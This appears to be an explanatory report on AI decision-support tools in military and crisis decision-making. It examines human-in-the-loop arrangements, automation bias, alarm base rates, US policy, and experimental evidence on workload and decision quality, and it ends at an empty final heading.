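# AI Decision Support in Crisis Management: Does It Help, and How Much Depends on the Human Role?

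## Decision support in a crisis, and where the human sits

AI decision-support systems in crisis management are software that gathers information, analyses it or recommends action during a war, an international confrontation or a disaster, while a person formally makes the decision. Navies use them to sort radar contacts, intelligence staffs use them to search and summarise reports, and emergency services use them to rank calls and send crews.

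Opinions differ on whether these systems improve decisions. One view is that they help in themselves. A crisis produces more information than people can read, and software reads faster, so a staff with the software should decide better than the same staff without it. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) leans towards this view. It orders American agencies to speed up adoption and remove barriers to it, though it also orders testing. The other view is that the benefit depends on what the person has to do, so the same software can help under one arrangement and harm under another. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, takes roughly this view in its review of AI for military commanders, which treats the person and the machine as a single system with its own capabilities and limits. If this second view is right, the software's accuracy alone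 is a poor guide to whether it will improve decisions.

### One incident, four tasks

In this report, a crisis is a situation with high stakes, little time and incomplete information, in which a wrong act may be irreversible. In a hypothetical example, two states claim the same strait. At 02:10, a frigate from one of them is holding its position when it detects a small vessel eleven nautical miles away, closing at 40 knots with no lights or transponder signal. The vessel will arrive in about sixteen minutes. It could be carrying smugglers, a coastguard crew trying to provoke a response, or explosives. Firing might start a war if the vessel is carrying smugglers or a coastguard crew, but waiting might lose the frigate if it is carrying explosives.

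The first task is to notice the boat. Here the AI is usually a classifier, a model trained on many labelled radar tracks and camera images to give each new one a label and a score, such as "attack craft, 0.82". A second model may compare the track with normal traffic and flag it as odd. Both models can process hundreds of contacts at once, which no watch officer can. But CSET warns that these systems tend to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo on military risk by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, also lists false signals deliberately supplied by an adversary among the ways such tools may go wrong.

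Next the crew must work out what the contact means. Software can combine the radar track with intercepted radio traffic, satellite pictures and reports from the port the boat left. A language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to read and write prose, can summarise forty messages in a paragraph and draft the assessment for headquarters. That paragraph may predict both where the boat will be at 02:20 and what the boat's crew intends. The boat's position is a matter of physics, but for human behaviour, as CSET point out, there are neither accurate models nor directly observed data. A language model can write up both predictions in the same assured tone, and may invent a justification for the weaker one.

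The options come next. Each is a course of action, a proposed plan that sets out who does what, with which means and when. The captain's options might range from a radio call and a turn away, to sending up the helicopter, to warning shots and direct fire. The later ones are escalation, meaning steps that raise the intensity or scope of a conflict. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a similar case in targeting. An analyst picks a target from a ranked list that gives a confidence level, sources and an estimate of civilian harm for each entry, then asks for ways to strike it. The analyst learns that the target is about to move and asks again for a plan, this time using only forces already in place. The new plan comes with a note that the only available munition has a larger blast radius. The commander and a military lawyer then weigh the target's possible escape against the added danger to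 civilians.

In that example the software works and the people still have a real decision to make. The memo warns that such systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it". If the frigate's list omits turning away, the captain's careful choice among the remaining options does not restore that option.

Last, the crew has to coordinate the response. The helicopter, a second ship, the air-defence team and headquarters all need orders or news, and somebody may need to ring the other side. Software can assign tasks, keep aircraft out of each other's way, track who is where and draft the messages. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls this layer orchestration and says it is the part that discussions of military AI most often miss. The Pentagon's Maven Smart System, which became a formal programme in March 2026, started in intelligence and targeting before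 expanding into orchestration.

### Four stages of automation

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) provides the standard way of describing how work is divided between people and machines. It splits a job into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and acting. Designers can set each stage separately, anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic. The frigate might have almost complete automation in the first stage, a good deal in the second, a little in the third and none in the fourth. No single level of automation therefore describes the whole ship, and a trial showing that software summarises reports well is not evidence that it should recommend when to fire.

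The stages match the captain's four tasks fairly well, but not perfectly, because a summary can partly determine the decision, for example by leaving out the port report.

For the decision stage, the paper uses a ten-step scale based on work by Sheridan and William Verplank in the 1970s. At the lowest step, the computer offers no help. Higher up, it offers every alternative, then a few, then one. At the next step, it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at the one after that, it does so unless the person vetoes it within a set time. At the highest steps, it acts first and informs the person afterwards, or not at all.

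Parasuraman and colleagues also argued that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". An officer who used to read the raw radar picture now checks labels, which calls for a different kind of attention. So they proposed judging a design first by its effects on the person (mental workload, awareness of the situation, complacency, loss of skill) and only then by criteria such as reliability and the consequences of a mistake.

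### What "in the loop" can mean

A human is in the loop when nothing happens until a person approves it. A human is on the loop when the system acts unless a supervising person stops it. The two phrases do a lot of work in policy debates, and they leave most of the officer's actual job undescribed. On the frigate it could be any of these:

- Approving one option. The screen shows "fire warning shots" and a button. To refuse, the captain has to find a reason in the time left, probably from the same data the software used.
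- Choosing among several. The captain has to compare, which takes longer, and can only compare what is on the list. The order of the list may pull too.
- Judging first. The captain records a view of the boat before seeing the software's. This costs a minute or so, and in return a disagreement between the two tells the crew that something needs a second look.
- Holding a veto. The system will act at 02:18 unless somebody stops it. If the captain is busy with the helicopter, it acts.

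With a veto, the captain is on the loop. The other three arrangements all count as "in the loop", but there is no obvious reason to expect them to produce equally good decisions. The ten-step scale has no step for judging first, because it records what the computer offers, not when the person forms an opinion. The broader term "human-machine teaming" is more useful here. It means the division of work between people and a system, including who judges first, who checks and who can overrule.

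Time matters as much as formal authority. If a proper check takes four minutes and the software flags five contacts in sixteen minutes, the captain can check four of them and will have to approve or reject the fifth without a proper check. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 made this complaint about targeting. They argued that AI shortens the time available to step in, so human approval may not amount to control. This is the critics' argument rather than a measured result, but it can be tested.

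### Reliance, workload and awareness

People can misjudge a machine's advice in two ways. The first, automation bias, is following a system's wrong advice or missing a problem because the system did not flag it. A captain might fire because the system wrongly labeled a boat "attack craft," or a watch officer might overlook a second boat because no alarm sounded. The second, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a system's advice when it is right. Designers want calibrated reliance, which means accepting advice when it is likely right and rejecting it when it is likely wrong.

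Some made-up numbers show why catching errors is not enough. Suppose a system gives 100 recommendations and 90 are right. An officer who accepts everything gets 90 right. A sceptical officer catches six of the ten bad ones but also throws out fifteen good ones, and ends up with 81. A third catches the same six, throws out only three good ones, and gets 93. So a human check pays only if it removes more bad advice than good. (This assumes that every rejection reverses the outcome and that all mistakes cost the same. In a crisis they don't, and one sunken fishing boat could outweigh a great many correct calls.)

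Researchers also measure whether people are cognitively overloaded, meaning that information and tasks exceed what they can handle in the time available. The usual instrument is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, then their own performance, effort and frustration, each from 0 to 100. In the original version, they also choose which item mattered more in each of the fifteen possible pairs, and these choices determine the weights for an overall score. Many later studies use an unweighted average instead. Both scores are self-reported, and a low one is ambiguous because an officer may report an easy shift either when the software has relieved them of drudgery or when they have stopped checking it.

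Situation awareness means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to come next. The best-known test of it is a freeze-and-ask method that the engineer Mica Endsley developed in the 1980s. The experimenter stops a simulation without warning, blanks the screens and asks the crew questions, such as how many contacts are within ten miles, which of them is a threat and where it will be in three minutes. The experimenter can check the answers against the simulator's data, so the result doesn't depend on how aware the crew felt. However, the method needs a simulator, the pauses interrupt the work, and somebody must decide beforehand which facts are worth asking about. A crew can also understand the situation and still choose badly, so the test doesn't replace a direct measure of the decision.

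### What official rules require of the person

The main American text is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. According to the department's summary, designers must build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive sets no minimum level of judgment and, as a Pentagon official told Breaking Defense on its release, does not ban any particular weapon. It classifies weapons mainly by the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. America's allies do not all use the same wording. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, counts three policy formulas among Australia's partners.

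The directive covers weapons but not decision-support software. It would apply to a gun on the frigate that chose its own targets, but not to the software that labelled the boat and put "fire" at the top of the list, because a person gives the order. Rosen and Anderson-Samways call this a gap and want the directive to require a named, accountable individual for each engagement, careful review of each AI-generated target at each stage, and a readable record of the system's reasoning. They leave open the harder question of how long a careful review should take.

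The directive's test is whether a system can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". CSIS would close the gap by reading this test as one that software directing a force can meet, just as a drone can. This seems right for software that acts alone. It helps less with the frigate, because a tool that waits for the captain's approval does not meet the test, however little the approval involves.

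NSPM-11, signed on 5 June 2026, required the directive to be updated within ninety days, by 3 September, and reviewed every year after that. It is unclear whether the department met that deadline. A week after the order, US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, concerned that a hurried rewrite could reduce testing or limit human judgement. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued for tightening the definitions because people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised".

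Some in Congress want the requirement in law, where a department cannot rewrite it. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a draft defence act from June that would require the department to ensure appropriate human judgment and keep "ultimate human responsibility" for force with commanders and operators. A separate bill, Kelly's (2026) *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, would also set requirements for human judgment, again for autonomous weapons. Congress had already enacted a narrower provision on notification when the department waives the directive, recorded in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

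Less binding guidance does cover decision support. A 2021 Pentagon memo set out six tenets of responsible AI, including real-time monitoring. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, published a survey of officials on ten AI projects, some of them meant to improve tactical decisions. Three of the ten officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, and four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample was small, at ten of more than 300 projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage. The official who directed the review also told NPR that the tenets are "a memo" and not a department instruction.

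In 2023, the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. It is not legally binding, but it applies to military AI in general and comes closer to the captain's problem than the directive does. It says that endorsing states should train the people who use or approve these systems to understand the systems' limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, still cited the declaration in September 2025, alongside the texts of the international summits on responsible military AI. The first version also called for human control over every action critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use, but the version that states endorsed from November 2023 left this out.

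In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their one-sentence statement has no means of verification and covers only the decision itself, not the warnings and analysis that reach a leader beforehand. American policy at the time went further. A framework issued alongside National Security Memorandum 25 in October 2024 barred agencies from using AI to remove the human from steps critical to informing or executing a president's nuclear decision. NSPM-11 rescinded that memorandum "and associated guidance", which appears to include the framework. Other nuclear policy may well keep the same rule, as may the classified annex that NSPM-11 promised within ninety days.

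## What theory predicts about speed, warning and human checks

The case for using AI in crisis decisions starts with the mistakes people make without it. Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, opposes a large role for AI in decisions to go to war but presents this case fairly. Leaders have overrated their chances of victory throughout the history of war, and fear, revenge and frustration have driven some of them into reckless wars. Analysts make mistakes too. In February 2022, many Russian and Western experts expected Russia to overwhelm Ukraine quickly. Software that fills some of the gaps in what leaders know, and isn't driven by these emotions, might prevent some of these mistakes.

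Relief from overload is a more modest benefit, but probably a more certain one. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, cites a study in which people did better by hand when they had one simple thing to control, but better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. She takes this as a sign that computer help works best when workload is high, as it usually is in a crisis. In another study she cites, pilots planned in more depth under autopilot when the emergency was in the aircraft itself, but in less depth when the trouble came from conditions outside, presumably because the autopilot was dealing with it.

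AI might also disrupt groupthink, the tendency of a close group under pressure to settle on one view and stop questioning it. In *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024) put a hypothetical Chinese blockade of Taiwan to a workshop of technology and regional experts and discussed what an AI adviser would change. The AI could generate objections to the plan everyone likes, or an option nobody has mentioned. This would also help counter anchoring, the tendency to fixate on the first option raised.

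In a brief for Erskine's 2025 collection of policy advice, *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes argue that AI could help a leader in a nuclear crisis see that the adversary may be acting out of fear, and that the leader's own moves may have caused it. They base this on theory and on thought experiments about past confrontations such as the Cuban missile crisis, which can show that AI could help in this way but not how often it would. They also warn that relying on AI could crowd out the personal contact through which leaders come to trust each other.

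### Groupthink, false confidence and lost skill

The Taiwan workshop also produced the opposite prediction about groupthink. A group that thinks highly of an AI adviser may converge on its answer. One expert compared having the AI in the room to having Henry Kissinger at the table, and few intelligence analysts would contradict Kissinger under time pressure.

Which prediction comes true probably depends on what the group asks the software for, and when. Members can converge on the software's recommendation if the meeting opens with it, but not if they write down their own views first and then ask the software only to find weaknesses in them. Chivvis and Kavanagh add that prior training and experience with the system could be decisive.

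If every staff uses similar models, every staff may miss the same deception. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) call this problem algorithmic monoculture in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*. Good meeting habits do less about it because it starts before the meeting. Having different ministries use different models could reduce the risk. It would also help with another of the workshop's worries, that the best-funded department would build the best system and gain influence through it. But models from different companies may have learned from much the same material, so somebody would need to test whether they make different mistakes.

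Renic's main objection is that AI can create false confidence. A forecast that a war has a 70% chance of success means little until somebody defines success. For Ukraine, success could mean surviving as an independent state, recovering the land lost since 2022, or recovering Crimea too. Morale, will and luck also matter but are hard to capture in data. Renic points to Vietnam, where American decision-makers trusted statistics such as enemy body counts and underestimated their opponents' determination. Erskine similarly worries that AI will bring "unwarranted certainty and singularity" to judgments about whether a war is permissible.

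One reply is that the Americans did all this in Vietnam without AI. Human advisers can be just as overconfident, and software can at least show a range of outcomes instead of a single number. The objection does seem weak for detecting objects, because engineers can test a missile classifier on thousands of recorded tracks and find out how often a score of 0.9 is right. It still seems strong for predictions about intentions and victory, since nobody has thousands of comparable blockades on which to test a forecast that a government will give in.

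Renic also expects AI to strengthen action bias, the tendency to prefer acting to waiting even when waiting is wiser. A tool that produces plans for using force makes force easier to imagine and to order. Designers could require the tool to always list waiting as an option and to analyze its drawbacks and benefits as fully as those of the other options. That seems worth doing, though it wouldn't remove the pressure on a leader to be seen to act.

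Then there is lost skill. Bainbridge noticed that automation leaves people with the jobs designers couldn't automate, usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Both are harder than they sound:

- Skills fade without use, and an operator takes over just when something has gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual.
- Knowing the current situation takes time. Operators who ran plants by hand might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Somebody who takes over from a machine in an emergency gets no such warm-up.
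- Even highly motivated people can't keep effective watch for a rare event for more than about half an hour. An alarm can do the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails.
- If a computer makes a decision because human judgment wasn't good enough, it is unclear how a human is supposed to judge the result. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task".

Brittain-Hale and Soldaat extend the argument to command. They argue that commanders develop intuition by repeatedly making their own judgments, and that an officer who mostly approves recommendations gets less of this practice.

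The standard reply is practice, which Bainbridge herself suggested. Operators can take manual control for a short period in each shift, or train on simulators. She also noted that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because people so rarely have to step in. Almost no officer gets regular practice at real international crises, so exercises have always had to supply it, with or without AI. AI may therefore change little about how officers practise strategic judgment, but it could reduce their practice at everyday skills such as reading a raw radar picture, which they now keep up by doing their jobs. Operators also cannot rehearse a fault that nobody has foreseen, so training has to teach general strategies as well as drills.

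### Why most alarms about rare events are false

Suppose a warning system detects 95% of real attacks and gives a false alarm in 1% of assessments when there is no attack. These figures are invented, but they would be respectable. Suppose also that one assessment in 10,000 coincides with a real attack. Over 10,000 assessments, the system will produce on average 0.95 true alarms and about 100 false ones, so the chance that any given alarm is right is about 0.9%.

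In general, if *h* is the hit rate, *a* the false-alarm rate and *b* the base rate (how common real attacks are among the assessments), the chance that an alarm is right is

*h·b* / (*h·b* + *a*·(1 − *b*)).

When *b* is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first, so cutting false alarms would change the answer a lot, while raising the hit rate to 100% would barely change it.

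A second check can make an alarm more reliable. Suppose a different sensor, running different software, has the same hit and false-alarm rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently. Both systems will report a real attack 90% of the time and a non-existent one 0.01% of the time. That leaves about 0.9 true double alarms for every false one, so a double alarm is right about 47% of the time. A third independent check would raise this to about 99%. However, extra checks take time, and requiring two systems to agree raises the share of attacks missed from 5% to nearly 10%.

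Almost all of this gain depends on the second check being independent of the first. If it runs the same software on the same data, it repeats the first one's mistakes, and the chance that the alarm is real stays at 0.9%. Partial overlap is nearly as bad. An independent check confirms one in a hundred of the first system's false alarms, but if overlap raises that to one in ten, a double alarm is right only about 8% of the time. An officer who looks at the same screen and agrees with it may be only partly independent in this way.

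*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) shows that once a person's errors and an AI's overlap beyond a certain point, no rule for combining their answers and confidence levels can beat the better of the two. This result doesn't cover discussions in which people arrive at a new answer, so a staff that argues about the evidence could in principle do better than one that votes. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows that people can do worse with an AI than without one when they treat overlapping information as independent. In the warning example, a leader who mistook a repeated alarm for an independent one would put the chance of attack at 47% when it was really 0.9%.

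An AI alarm is more likely to be right in a crisis, because the base rate of attacks is higher than in calm periods. If one assessment in 100 coincides with an attack, a single alarm is right 49% of the time, and two independent alarms together are right 99% of the time. But people can't tell from the alarm which base rate applies. They have to estimate it from politics, by judging whether this government would attack today, in this way, and for what purpose. Their estimate can serve as an independent check on the sensors if it doesn't come from the same data and the same model. A frightened leader may also set the base rate far too high, and the alarm will then seem to confirm the fear.

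An alarm that leaves only a 0.9% chance of a real attack is still useful, because it has raised that chance about 94-fold, from one in 10,000 to roughly one in 106. That easily justifies waking a commander or turning another sensor towards the launch site, but not firing anything. Benjamin Zala, in Erskine's collection, recommends restricting the uses of AI-assisted warning data, and gives priority to tasks such as working out evasive manoeuvres and verifying arms control. This seems right, since a false alarm does far less damage in those tasks than in a decision to retaliate. Real early-warning systems have raised serious false alarms.

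### When a human check helps

A human check pays only if it removes more bad advice than good, as the three officers with 100 recommendations showed, and the exact condition is easy to write down. Take a choice with two options, so that rejecting one means taking the other. Let the system be wrong with probability *e*. Let the person reject wrong advice with probability *d*, and right advice with probability *f*. The team reaches the right answer in two ways: the system is right and the person leaves it alone, or the system is wrong and the person catches it. Its accuracy is therefore

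(1 − *e*)(1 − *f*) + *e·d*.

The system alone is right with probability 1 − *e*, so the check raises accuracy only if *e·d* (errors caught) is greater than (1 − *e*)·*f* (good advice overruled).

| System's error rate (*e*) | Wrong advice rejected (*d*) | Right advice rejected (*f*) | System alone | System with person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 5% | 90% | 90.5% |
| 10% | 20% | 5% | 90% | 87.5% |
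| 2% | 50% | 5% | 98% | 94.1% |

In the top row, the reviewer catches half of the system's errors and overrules one good recommendation in twenty, which raises accuracy by only half a percentage point. In the middle row, time pressure has cut the share of errors caught to a fifth, and the review lowers accuracy. (How often people actually miss a machine's errors has to be measured in experiments.) In the bottom row, the reviewer is as good as in the top row but the system is better, and the review lowers accuracy by almost four points. Even if this reviewer caught every error, the team would reach only 95.1%, because the reviewer would still overrule one good recommendation in twenty. For review to improve accuracy when the system errs 2% of the time, the person must be more than 49 times as likely to reject wrong advice as right advice. At a 10% error rate, the person must be more than nine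 times as likely.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove a more general version and apply it to seven sets of clinical data. In each, clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer (a simulated AI in five of the seven) and then decided. The team beat both the clinicians alone and the AI alone in three cases, and in all three the clinicians had initially been slightly more accurate than the AI. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians and the team did worse than the AI alone, which the paper calls a "dominance trap". In the paper's knee-scan data, radiologists rejected wrong advice 203 times and right advice 249 times, and ended up 77% accurate, compared with 80% for the AI. These were specialists reading images, not officers in a confrontation, so the rates won't carry over, but the trap should because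 it follows from the arithmetic.

Lowering *f* can therefore be worth more than raising *d*. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compared two arrangements across ten datasets in which the AI was right 77% of the time. In the first, people saw the AI's advice and could change their minds. In the second, another person judged independently and broke the tie whenever the first person and the AI disagreed. The tiebreakers rejected wrong AI answers only 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people who saw the advice, but the tiebreaker arrangement was still more accurate. People who have already made up their minds seldom switch to the AI's answer, even when it is correct, whereas a second person often reaches the correct answer independently. A crisis staff could use this arrangement when it has a second qualified officer and a few minutes to spare.

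These results can reverse if one kind of error does more harm than the other. Suppose that all the advice is to act, such as to fire. In the bottom row of the table, the reviewer prevents one wrong act and causes 4.9 wrong refusals per 100 recommendations. The check is still worthwhile if a wrong act does more than 4.9 times as much harm as a wrong refusal. The general threshold is (1 − *e*)·*f* / (*e·d*). If time pressure cuts *d* to 20% here as well, the threshold rises to 12.25.

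A crisis may well meet that condition. A refusal often leaves the chance to act a little later with better information, as in the frigate example, where a captain who declines to fire at 02:12 can still fire at 02:16. A wrong attack, such as sinking a coastguard boat, can't be undone and may start a war. Acting wrongly on a machine's advice may have even worse consequences than an ordinary mistake. Ashley Deeks, a law professor who wrote another of the briefs for Erskine, thinks adversaries may be more willing to forgive human error than machine error.

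The condition can also fail. With an explosive boat a minute away, a wrong refusal may lead to the loss of the ship and everyone on it. Likewise, a government that expects a first strike to destroy its nuclear forces will see waiting as very dangerous. Here AI might help indirectly. Zala suggests that better anomaly detection could make a state more confident that its forces would survive an attack. That confidence makes refusal less risky, so a human check is more likely to be useful.

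All this assumes that the reviewer weighs the consequences as the country would. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) gives a reason to doubt this. An officer who wrongly overrides the system will take the blame personally, while one who follows it can blame the AI. The officer's safest course is then to reject very little, which lowers both *d* and *f*.

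### Where the saved time goes

AI's supporters often promise both speed and better judgment. Kathleen Hicks, then US deputy defence secretary, said in 2023 that AI could help commanders decide both faster and better. Suppose software cuts the time the frigate's crew needs to identify the boat from six minutes to one. The captain could use the five minutes saved to call the boat by radio and reconsider. But nobody gets more time to think if the ship instead fires five minutes sooner, or if headquarters gives the same crew several times as many contacts to deal with.

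The time saved may also be smaller than it looks. Amoroso and colleagues call one version of this the illusion of buying time. A nuclear missile typically takes less than 30 minutes to arrive, and somebody has to verify the alarm within that time. Verification may take longer when the warning comes from AI, because high average accuracy doesn't show whether a particular alarm is right, the software may make mistakes no person would make, and its reasoning is hard to inspect. If the warning comes three minutes sooner but verification takes four minutes longer, the leader has one minute less to decide.

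The words "than before" matter because officers had to verify warnings from older systems too. A design that shows the underlying sensor evidence with the alarm might even shorten the check. The illusion is therefore a risk, but nobody has shown that it is inevitable. It has at least one precedent outside warfare. Bainbridge mentions a study in which computer help made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well.

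How people use the time AI saves depends a good deal on who sets the deadline. Amoroso and colleagues distinguish time scarcity that is inherent, as with a missile in flight, from scarcity that an organisation induces. Their example of induced scarcity is Israel's reported use of AI to propose bombing targets in Gaza. According to anonymous sources in the magazines +972 and Local Call, output rose from 50 targets a year to 100 a day, and staff felt that superiors judged them by how many they produced. If the reports are accurate, the software saved analysts a great deal of time, and the command used it to produce more targets. With different incentives, such as credit for catching bad targets, analysts could have used some of that time for checking.

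Between rival states, the fear of being second has a similar effect. Suppose each side has ten minutes to decide and AI saves them both four. If both use the four minutes to think, both are better off. But if one side suspects that the other will use them to strike first, it has a reason to hurry too, and both end up with less time than they had without AI. If each side would rather wait and hurries only out of fear, a hotline or an agreement on what the systems are allowed to do may reassure them enough to stop this. Reassurance won't help much when striking first brings a large advantage whatever the other side does, and states will then probably use the saved time to act faster. Renic wants states to protect some "slack", time deliberately left for political, legal and moral argument. A government could work out the latest safe moment to act and forbid irreversible steps before it. This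 rule is far easier to keep if the government's forces can survive the wait.

The Taiwan workshop gave some reason to think that AI would slow a crisis down instead. When the experts were offered a hypothetical assistant that proposed military options, they immediately wanted to know how it worked and the reasons for its recommendations. They also wanted to compare its advice with that of the human specialists in the room, so the assistant gave them more advice to consider. Other people's use of AI would cause delay as well. The experts considered a fake video of Taiwan's president under arrest by Chinese security forces, which officials would have to check while the public demanded a response. They also struggled to interpret China's moves once they believed an AI might be making them, since an aggressive step could be deliberate or a malfunction.

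Some of this delay is useful, such as time spent asking why the system prefers a blockade-running convoy, because the answer bears on the decision. Time spent authenticating a video is mostly lost, and the public anger the video stirs up may leave leaders with fewer options by the end. Chivvis and Kavanagh also note that a slow government can lose the initiative. Their experts were talking through a scenario with no real deadline, so they could keep asking questions. National leaders, who may have days, could plausibly do the same, but a watch officer with sixteen minutes and five contacts on the screen probably couldn't.

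## Laboratory experiments on workload and decision quality

The experts in the Taiwan workshop had no deadline, but laboratory researchers can set one. They give people a task with and without an aid, and measure how long people take, how often they are right, how much effort they report and how well they understand the situation. An aid can make people faster without making them more accurate, or make them more accurate while they understand less of the situation.

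### Redirecting a missile

In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain studied the future job of controlling the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile the US Navy was developing that could be redirected in flight. The Navy expected to launch up to 128 missiles in a single strike. If a new target appeared, such as an air-defence launcher that had just started transmitting, a controller would have to choose a missile to divert, often within minutes.

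The participants were 64 undergraduates who had about an hour and a half of training and passed a quiz on reading the display. Six others failed the quiz. Each participant made two decisions from a printed table of missiles and targets. For one decision, the table also had circles, shaded from white to black, to show how well each of three candidate missiles suited the new target. The researchers gave half of the students intelligence that the algorithm had not used and that made its top choice wrong.

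Students decided significantly faster with the circles. The effect was large (partial eta squared = 0.374): the aid accounted for about 37% of the variation in decision time after setting aside the other factors in the design. Accuracy with and without the aid did not differ significantly (p = 0.222). But students with the aid made more mistakes when its recommendation was wrong than when it was right (p = 0.024). They took no longer over the wrong recommendations, so the conflict between the circles and the intelligence apparently didn't make them think longer.

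It is easy to read too much into the accuracy result, because the aid was wrong for half of the students. That error rate was useful for the experiment but far higher than a navy would knowingly accept. If the aid had been right nine times in ten, the same students might well have been more accurate with it than without it. The time result is more worrying because, in theory, an aid's main benefit in a crisis is that it gives people time to check, and these students did not use the time for that.

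In response, Cummings and Guerlain decided that software in the next prototype would identify which missiles could reach the target but would not recommend one. The software would take over the tedious search through fuel, warheads and timings, and controllers would still choose the missile. The researchers planned to reconsider recommendations once they knew more about how controllers decide.

A later simulation of the same job tested how many missiles one person could handle. In it, 42 US Navy personnel supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles while doing other tasks. At 16, their situation awareness and their results on three performance measures fell significantly. The researchers proposed that performance drops sharply once a person is busy for more than about 70% of the time. If that holds more widely, crisis staff will become overloaded well before they are busy all the time.

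### Planning a route

Decision aids have done better at route planning, where a computer can calculate the best route if the map is right. *Impacts of decision support systems on cognition and performance* (2024) tested people on planning routes for gathering intelligence. This is harder than finding the shortest path because the sites may be far apart, the information may have to be collected at certain times, and new requests may arrive halfway through.

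In the first of two experiments, each map showed one route for each of two trucks, and participants chose the best overall plan. The aid helped indirectly, because people who used it relied more on heuristics, or rules of thumb, which led to better routes. In the second experiment, each map showed a single route, and participants chose the best two, one after the other. This time the aid improved decisions directly and reduced the workload that people reported.

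Workload and decision quality therefore both improved in the second experiment, as supporters of decision support hope. The contrast with the first experiment suggests that the layout of a choice affects how an aid helps, though the experiments also differed in other ways. Relying on rules of thumb helps only when the rules suit the problem. A planner who always takes the aid's cheapest route, for example, will choose badly if that route passes an enemy position missing from the map.

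Marquez and Cummings (2008), in *Design and Evaluation of Path Planning Decision Support for Planetary Surface Exploration*, found a clearer trade-off. With less automation, people planned routes that were up to 35% worse than the best possible route. With more automation, the gap fell to a few per cent and people saved an average of 1.5 minutes, but they had lower situation awareness and showed automation bias. That trade-off would probably be good for a delivery firm, but it is worse for a relief convoy after an earthquake, when somebody has to notice that a bridge on the recommended route may have collapsed.

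### Aids that add to the load

Software can also make people busier. In the first experiment of *Supporting dynamic change detection*, 51 people defended a simulated ship by classifying aircraft and responding to hostile ones. Those given an extra tool to help them notice changes on the display reported a higher workload, and hostile aircraft hit their ship more often, by about three-quarters of a standard deviation (d = 0.77). Their classification accuracy did not differ significantly from that of people without the tool. The higher workload and extra hits probably occurred because the tool gave people one more thing to watch.

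Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, had operators each supervise four armed drones with one of four levels of support. Performance was worst at the level designed to prevent overload, where the software forecast periods of heavy work and suggested ways to relieve them. Operators who could see the whole forecast tried to perfect the schedule for every drone instead of dealing with the next few minutes, and the extra planning overwhelmed them.

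The highest level of automation, at which the software acted unless the operator objected, gave the best results on several measures, but it also led to drones destroying more friendly targets. A few such errors may barely change an overall score when most strikes succeed, even though in a crisis one of them could matter more than all the other strikes.

Most of the delay in the drone experiment came from operators losing track of what was happening, rather than from giving commands or dealing with a queue of requests. That limits what a faster recommendation can achieve. If the captain of the frigate has not noticed that the helicopter needs new orders, it makes little difference whether the software drafts them in two seconds or twenty.

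More information can slow people down as well. In a route-planning experiment that included a robot, people decided fastest when they had the least information. Those who had the most disagreed on which source to use, and many preferred sources that were unsuitable for completing the mission. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* reports that explanations of the software's reasoning did not make people more accurate at finding a hostile ship, although response times suggest that people took the explanations in. This may be because they were already using their memory to keep track of the ships' past moves, or because they could recognise hostile behaviour without an explanation once the software had pointed to the right ship.

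The 2026 review *Applications of human-machine collaborative decision-making* finds that people are most overloaded when they have little time to evaluate a machine's suggestions or interpret complicated outputs. It advises designers against having the person and the machine process the same information. Dividing the information could also make the person a more independent check on the machine. On the frigate, the software could follow the radar track while an officer considers what the other government wants. But the officer would still need enough of the sensor evidence to tell when the track is wrong.

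### When the automation stops

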